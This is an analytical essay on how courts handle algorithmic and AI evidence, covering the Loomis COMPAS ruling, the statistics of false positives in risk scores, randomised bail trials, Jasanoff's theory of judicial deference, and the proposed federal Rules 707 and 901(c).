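The leading case on this protection is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them.

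The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited the scores. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

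Loomis argued that the score violated due process because he could not check its accuracy while Northpointe kept the method secret, because it was based on group data instead of an individual assessment, and because it took his sex into account. He also argued that COMPAS would fail *Daubert*, but the court declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

The justices answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers behind the score, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other information showed the score to be wrong. This is only a partial answer, since a defendant can confirm every input and still not know whether the inputs are weighted sensibly. A defence expert had testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

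The argument about sex raised the question of accuracy most directly. The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool ignoring this would misclassify both. Loomis replied that an accurate generalisation can still be unlawful. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's different minimum ages for men and women buying weak beer, although the state had statistics about young men's drinking. The Wisconsin court did not have to resolve this, because *Craig* concerned equal protection and Loomis had brought only a due process claim.

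The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may help a judge divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of that supervision. It may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five written warnings:

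- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
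- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

In a footnote, the justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of the research. Yet they decided which purposes the score could serve and what a judge had to read alongside it. In Jasanoff's terms, they helped construct the score's authority by deciding how far courts should trust it, even though they had not determined whether it was accurate. This reading is an inference from *Science at the Bar*, published two decades before the ruling.

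The limits are hard to apply. The court permits judges to use the score in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely, but restricts its use in deciding whether to send them to prison. When the choice is between probation and prison, these are nearly the same question. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Loomis's sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this, although a defendant would find such a statement almost impossible to disprove.

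Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, wanted judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but her colleagues refused it without giving a reason. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the warnings, while *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company's own account under its later name, Equivant, presented the decision as affirming the use of COMPAS.

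### The dispute over false positives

The warning about minority offenders drew on an analysis that ProPublica, a news organisation, had published seven weeks before the ruling. Its reporters studied about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as high-risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

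Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people by two common measures. The figures here are invented, not COMPAS results. In each group, 70 percent of the people labelled high-risk reoffend (the score's precision), and 70 percent of reoffenders are labelled high-risk (its sensitivity). But 60 percent of group A reoffend, compared with 30 percent of group B.

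| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (70 percent) | 420 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk (reoffenders ÷ 0.7) | 600 | 300 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 180 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 400 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 180/400 = 45 percent | 90/700 = 13 percent |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is therefore three and a half times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, the definitions imply that

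false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity.

If precision and sensitivity are the same for both groups but the reoffending rate p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless precision is perfect or the score finds no reoffenders. Better data could narrow the gap. With precision and sensitivity both at 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to 15 and 4 percent, but one would still be three and a half times the other. More data of the same kind would not remove this difference, because the difference follows from how the measures are defined. Nor would more data correct a bias in how police make arrests, and these studies usually count a new arrest as reoffending.

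Equal false positive rates would create a different inequality, because a high-risk label would be correct more often in one group than in the other. If both groups had a false positive rate of 13 percent and a sensitivity of 0.7, the label would be correct for 89 percent of those who received it in group A and 70 percent in group B. A judge reading a score has reason to care about this percentage, called precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. Statistics can show the errors each choice would produce, but who should bear them is a legal and moral question.

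### Do scores improve on judges?

A defender of risk scores can accept all of this and still point out that judges predict risk whether or not they have a score, and nobody publishes their error rates. The Wisconsin justices worried that courts often leave decisions about treatment and supervision to intuition. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting pretrial misconduct, Courthouse News reports. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same inputs, and researchers can test it and correct its faults. It can also keep people out of jail by identifying those who pose little risk.

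The evidence that risk scores are accurate is respectable but modest. The justices in *Loomis* cited a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory and 71 percent accurate. A 2010 validation study for California's prison system found that the COMPAS scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Abrahamson also cited research by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted about as well as COMPAS. That result weakens the case for secrecy more than the case for prediction, since a court could publish a four-factor formula in full.

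An accurate score does not guarantee better decisions, because a judge may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested this with a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the score and its recommendation for a random half of the cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and the judge's choice in each between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit.

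The difficulty is that nobody can observe a false positive directly. If a defendant gets cash bail, researchers cannot know whether that person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Randomisation gets round this because the share of such people should be the same in both halves. If the judge releases more of them after seeing the score, the judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer. With ℓ as the cost of an unnecessary bail decision relative to a release that ends in rearrest, the effect of the score is

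change in cost = change in (released and rearrested) − ℓ × change in (released and not rearrested),

where each term is a share of all cases. Researchers can observe both.

The trial found no statistically significant improvement in the judge's decisions, but the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show that the score did affect them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 149 of 344 cases (43 percent) without seeing the recommendation and in 173 of 335 (52 percent) after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge still imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it. About a quarter of all defendants got cash bail either way, so the score influenced who got cash bail more than how many did. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man accused of attacking his fiancée,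 in which the presiding official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had decided every case. They could calculate only a range, since no defendants had their bail set this way, but following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by rearrest. Below that ratio, neither approach was clearly preferable.

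These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge. The interim results count against the assumption that giving a judge a validated score will improve decisions, but they do not rule out that scores could help the judges who, by Rambachan's estimate, make systematic mistakes.

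Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests in a larger trial in four Utah counties. In Dane County the PSA's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge, but in Utah the judges were harsher than the PSA. They imposed cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46.1 percent when they had. Among only the cases where the PSA recommended release, the figures were about 80 and 72 percent, so judges who saw that advice still rejected it most of the time. They also decided on paper, with no hearing and no lawyer for either side, so the procedure lacked the opponent whom Jasanoff expects to expose the weak points in expert evidence.

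Imai and colleagues also identify a problem that better prediction cannot solve. A conventional score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone without cash bail, but not how bail would change that outcome. Suppose that two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of rearrest if released without bail. Bail might reduce the first defendant's chance to 10 percent and leave the second's unchanged. Their risk scores are identical and may both be accurate, but there is a safety reason to impose bail only on the first. For some defendants, bail could even make rearrest more likely. The researchers propose "triage scores" that compare the likely results of each decision and include the burdens of detention, although they have not yet built one for courts.

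### How much deference a score deserves

In *Serviceable Truths*, Jasanoff (2015) argues that the central question about science in court is how much deference a claim deserves in a particular legal setting, not how good the science is. Her standard is serviceable truth, which must meet tests of scientific acceptability and support a reasoned decision while protecting the people at risk.

Jasanoff arranges scientific claims in a four-level "cascade of deference." The law should defer most to claims at the top and least to those at the bottom, but it has a role at every level. Her article does not discuss algorithms, so the last column of the table is an inference.

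| Level | When it applies | What the law should ask | Applied to a risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Experts present a claim as unbiased fact | Which people and procedures produced the claim? | The defendant's record and the calculation from it; Loomis could check only the record |
| Consensus | The relevant experts agree | Who gave these experts authority, and what value choices did they make? | Whether the score predicts well for people like the defendant; in *Loomis* the studies conflicted |
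| Precaution | Knowledge is uncertain and the harm may be severe and irreversible | Who framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who bears the harm, and what can those affected teach? | Whether to detain a particular person because similar people often reoffend |
| Subsidiarity | Facts are missing or deeply disputed, or people cannot agree on what the problem is | Which communities may keep their own approach, and how must they account for it? | Whether future risk should affect punishment at all |

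The table suggests that a single score can contain claims at several levels. A judge might defer to the count of earlier arrests but refuse to let the resulting score determine whether the sentence is probation or prison. The warnings in *Loomis* partly follow this pattern. States already differ on the last question. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, while Louisiana permits some courts to use one.

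A court that asks Jasanoff's question must still ask whether the score is accurate. The missing Wisconsin validation study is the kind of gap that Huber and Foster wanted judges to notice, and a score that predicts no better than chance deserves no deference at any level. But refusing deference can also lead to injustice. In one of Jasanoff's examples, a California court made Charlie Chaplin support a child although blood tests had shown that he was not the father.

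Precaution poses a harder problem, because Jasanoff wants the law to protect people exposed to risk, and a bail decision puts two groups at risk. Defendants can suffer serious and lasting harm if they are detained unnecessarily, and other people can suffer it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Jasanoff's questions about vulnerability and distribution require a court to consider both groups, but they do not settle how to choose between them.

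*Science and Ethics of Algorithms in the Courtroom* (Rahnama, 2019) connects Jasanoff's field to risk scores more directly. Kia Rahnama argues that scores can intensify existing social biases while concealing them, and proposes that affected communities and offenders help shape policy on their use. That would give a say to people harmed by false positives, although victims of crime would have an equally good claim to take part.

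Dane County made the PSA routine before it had the results of the randomized trial. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. By then the local formula had long been recommending bail for some scores and release for others, which implies a view of how many unnecessary bail decisions are worth one avoided crime. Under Jasanoff's approach, the county would state that view openly and defend it to the people affected.

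## Output from artificial intelligence: who must answer for it in court?

A DNA analyst who relies on software must show under Rule 702 that the software is reliable. But a party can offer a program's output without an expert. Someone who ran a facial recognition search could testify to the result without knowing how the system works, or a party could file a certificate under Rule 902(13), which allows written proof that a machine's record is authentic. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts the federal evidence rules, Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either situation.

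Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives a starker example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A judge could probably exclude the testimony under Rule 403, which covers evidence more likely to mislead than to help, but that would be at the judge's discretion.

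### Why hearsay law does not fill the gap

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. If a neighbour told a police officer who committed an attack, the rule against hearsay would usually stop the officer from repeating the accusation in court. The neighbour would normally have to testify under oath and face cross-examination, which might reveal that the neighbour held a grudge or had not seen the attacker clearly. The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by people, so it does not include a program's output.

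The committee thinks hearsay law is poorly suited to AI output because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. A facial recognition system cannot answer a lawyer's questions, and although a chatbot can, it does not answer under oath. Its explanation of an earlier answer is also further output that may not describe how it produced that answer.

Bellin draws the opposite conclusion and would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence, so that judges would exclude them unless an exception applied. He has a point, since hearsay law already covers speakers whom nobody can question, including the dead. But many of the exceptions depend on human psychology. One admits what people say in the shock of a startling event, on the theory that they have had no time to invent a lie. That reasoning does not apply to software. Judges would often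 have to use the residual exception, Rule 807, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, so they would again have to decide whether the system is reliable.

### Judicial common sense

Jasanoff (2018), in *Science, Common Sense & Judicial Power in U.S. Courts*, identifies three decisions that judges make about science and technology. They decide whether an issue needs an expert, which experts and ways of reasoning deserve deference, and how to classify new things so that legal rules can apply to them. In her account, judges rely on common sense for all three, meaning assumptions that a culture shares so widely that people rarely notice or question them.

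Her main example is *Kumho Tire*, in which the Supreme Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all experts. The plaintiffs' expert, Dennis Carlson, was a mechanical engineer who had tested tyres at Michelin for ten years. He examined the failed tyre by sight and touch, did not find the signs of misuse he was looking for, and concluded that a defect had caused the blowout. The tyre was badly worn and had two inadequately repaired punctures.

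The appeals court thought the *Daubert* test did not apply to Carlson because he was like a beekeeper, who can testify from experience, without knowing the physics of flight, that bees take off into the wind. At the Supreme Court's oral argument, Chief Justice Rehnquist instead imagined "a common sense person" asking Carlson whether nails or a bald tread could have caused the blowout. Rehnquist said Carlson could not have seen hundreds of tyres with the same combination of faults, so he must be relying on a theory, and "you tell me who else believes that theory."

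Jasanoff observes that this question brings back the *Frye* test of general acceptance. In her reading, Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, made a kind of inspection himself rather than work through the *Daubert* factors, and even reproduced a picture from a tyre-care manual. He doubted a method that was said to interpret minute differences in wear but could not tell whether a tyre had travelled less than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. Jasanoff concludes that the Court increased judges' power over experts in the name of better science.

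Jasanoff does not show that the justices were wrong about the tyre, and they asked good questions. But most judges have some experience of worn tyres, while few know how a facial recognition system fails, and a chatbot's fluent answer may remind them of a well-informed person. Their common sense is therefore likely to be a poorer guide to artificial intelligence. This is an inference from her article, which mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of technologies that blur established legal categories.

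Deciding whether an issue needs an expert is already causing difficulty. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that a straightforward copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But she argued that if an investigator feeds those contents into an artificial intelligence tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool is doing an expert's work. Both results might reach the judge as printouts from the same phone. A judge who treats the second printout as a record will ask only whether it is authentic, but one who treats it as an opinion will ask whether the analysis is reliable.

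Judges must also decide how far to trust a system that nobody can explain. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, told Jasanoff that most judges require a scientific method to have been tested but often don't require a known error rate. When nobody can explain a system, its error rate in relevant tests may be the best evidence available, so judges who don't require one would lack the information they most need.

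### Two rulings on AI output

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was decided in a New York surrogate's court, which handles estates and trusts. An expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of a trust's losses. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to over about 16 years. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge acknowledged that the differences were small but thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. He ruled that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by artificial intelligence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing.

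The judge's experiment reflects a reasonable expectation that a calculation should give the same answer every time. Consistency does not establish accuracy, however, since a program can repeat the same mistake. The three figures differ by only about 0.3 percent, and comparing them does not show which, if any, is correct. Still, the experiment gave the court something like the results of cross-examination, by showing that repeating the question changed the answer.

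In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka claimed self-defence in a Washington trial court after he was charged with killing three people outside a bar. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a film-maker had sharpened with a commercial artificial intelligence program. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution objected that the program had added detail that was not in the original. The judge excluded the enhanced version under *Frye* because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique.

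The result depended on which group's acceptance counted. Rakoff made the same point to Jasanoff about general acceptance, saying the question is always "what's the relevant group." The judge who chose forensic analysts over film-makers had good reason to, because a film-maker may only want a clearer picture, while a jury needs to know what the camera recorded.

Both parties offered their evidence through a witness they presented as an expert, so neither ruling concerns the gap in Rule 702. The rulings show that judges can be sceptical of artificial intelligence when ordinary expert rules apply, but they do not show what a judge would do if a police officer simply read out a program's conclusion.

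### Proposed Rule 707

In November 2024 the evidence committee agreed to draft a rule on "machine-generated evidence". Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gives the example of a program's conclusions about DNA samples. The committee's parent body voted the next year to publish the draft for comment, and only the Justice Department voted against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Even the evidence committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said he did not know whether the rule should eventually be approved.

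The version published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. The party would have to meet Rule 702's requirements on helpfulness, data, methods and their application. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague. The American Bar Association called the whole rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department's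 representative similarly argued that judges can already regulate the need for experts through Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence.

Judges' power to require an expert does not make the rule redundant, because they may choose not to use it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that under current law a judge could admit a phone-analysis program's conclusions through a lay witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

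The Washington Legal Foundation also opposed the rule, though it supported the rule's goals. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The draft states what a party must prove when it has no expert, which could suggest that going without one is a normal option. Some commentators therefore wanted to require an expert every time. The American College of Trial Lawyers, by contrast, endorsed the rule on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains.

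The sharpest factual disagreement was over whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department said it had not yet appeared in court. Owens replied that federal defenders already see such evidence in their cases, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said the problem is occurring now, especially in criminal cases. *Weber* and *Puloka* do not settle the question, because both involved experts. A shortage of published rulings only weakly supports the Department's position, since judges do not write up every ruling.

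### The May 2026 redraft

After the comments, Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three versions. One required an expert to establish the output's reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine the expert. The committee preferred a version that "ordinarily" required the party offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

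The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra gave the example of a distance from Google Maps.

The new label raises the question of what counts as artificial intelligence. A draft on deepfakes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) defined it as software that does what people previously thought required human intelligence, a definition that depends on what people used to believe. The redraft of Rule 707 borrows its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. A simple formula for predicting rearrest would seem to qualify, although Rule 707 covers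 evidence at trial, not bail or sentencing. It is less clear whether a DNA program qualifies, a doubt the original label would have avoided, because a likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence about a past event.

Much of the redraft follows the gatekeeping view. The judge examines the evidence before trial, and the party offering it must prove that it meets Rule 702's standards. In its explanatory note, the committee also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. The second question is similar to one the NIST reviewers wanted courts to ask about DNA software.

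Under the note's approach, a judge should usually find that a party has failed to prove a system reliable if nobody can explain its results. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. Huber and Foster's example of the doctor supports this exception, since a record of right and wrong diagnoses can show how reliable a doctor is even if the doctor cannot explain them.

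Other parts of the redraft would help the opponent contest the evidence, as Jasanoff's account of how faults emerge would recommend. The party offering the output must give reasonable notice. The note also asks whether:

- people independent of the developer have evaluated the system;
- those evaluators and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licences;
- the system keeps records that allow someone to reproduce or audit the result;
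- the opponent has received information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

These questions go further than the Sixth Circuit did in *Gissantaner*, where it accepted a developer's peer-reviewed studies without requiring more independent ones. But the rule's text includes only the duty to give notice. The rest is advice in the note, so a judge could consider a developer's refusal to grant access and still admit the output.

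The redraft also does not settle whether anyone would have to answer questions in front of the jury. Roth pointed out that "providing" an expert need not mean calling one to testify, since judges sometimes accept written statements from experts in *Daubert* hearings. A party might satisfy the judge with a written statement and then present the output at trial through a technician who cannot explain it. The committee acknowledges concern about the lack of cross-examination. It suggests that the opponent could use other experts or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, much as the judge did in *Weber*. It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

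The version that required an expert at trial would have given jurors a person to question, which fits better with Jasanoff's emphasis on challenging the people behind a claim. It would also have made well-tested systems more expensive to use, including for defendants like Puloka who want to offer such evidence. A compromise could be to require a live expert only when the prosecution offers the output, but none of Capra's versions did this.

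### Deepfakes and the stalled rules

Rule 707 concerns output that a party openly attributes to artificial intelligence, whereas a deepfake is a fabricated recording or document that a party presents as genuine. Under Rule 901, the party offering a video normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the video can be enough, even though a good fake would also show recognisable people.

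Draft Rule 901(c) would create a two-step test. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with generative artificial intelligence. The party offering the item would then have to show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Simply calling a video a deepfake would not trigger the second step, because otherwise parties could force their opponents to defend every genuine recording.

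The Justice Department's representative asked how a challenger could pass the first step if nobody can detect a good deepfake. Capra replied that other clues may help, such as the device the file came from. Such clues are most useful to a challenger who can examine that device, so the rule would help least when the other side controls the original.

Capra described two rulings that he thought the draft would change. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake because it had not been sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. In another case, a defendant claimed that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake, and the court treated the claim as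 a question of how much weight to give the video.

Deepfake challenges still appear to be uncommon in federal courts. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey (a 45 percent response rate), only 15 had encountered one. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. A narrow majority of the judges without such experience still wanted the rules to address the issue. The committee decided to keep refining Rule 901(c) to have a text ready if the problem grew.

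In May 2026 the committee also held back Rule 707, and planned to discuss both drafts with technologists and litigators in the autumn, on October 15 according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Any version of Rule 707 was already more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the speed of technological change and the definition of artificial intelligence. The states have not agreed on a solution either, Bellin writes. For now, no rule clearly requires an expert when a lay witness repeats a program's conclusion in federal court, so the judge must decide whether to demand one.
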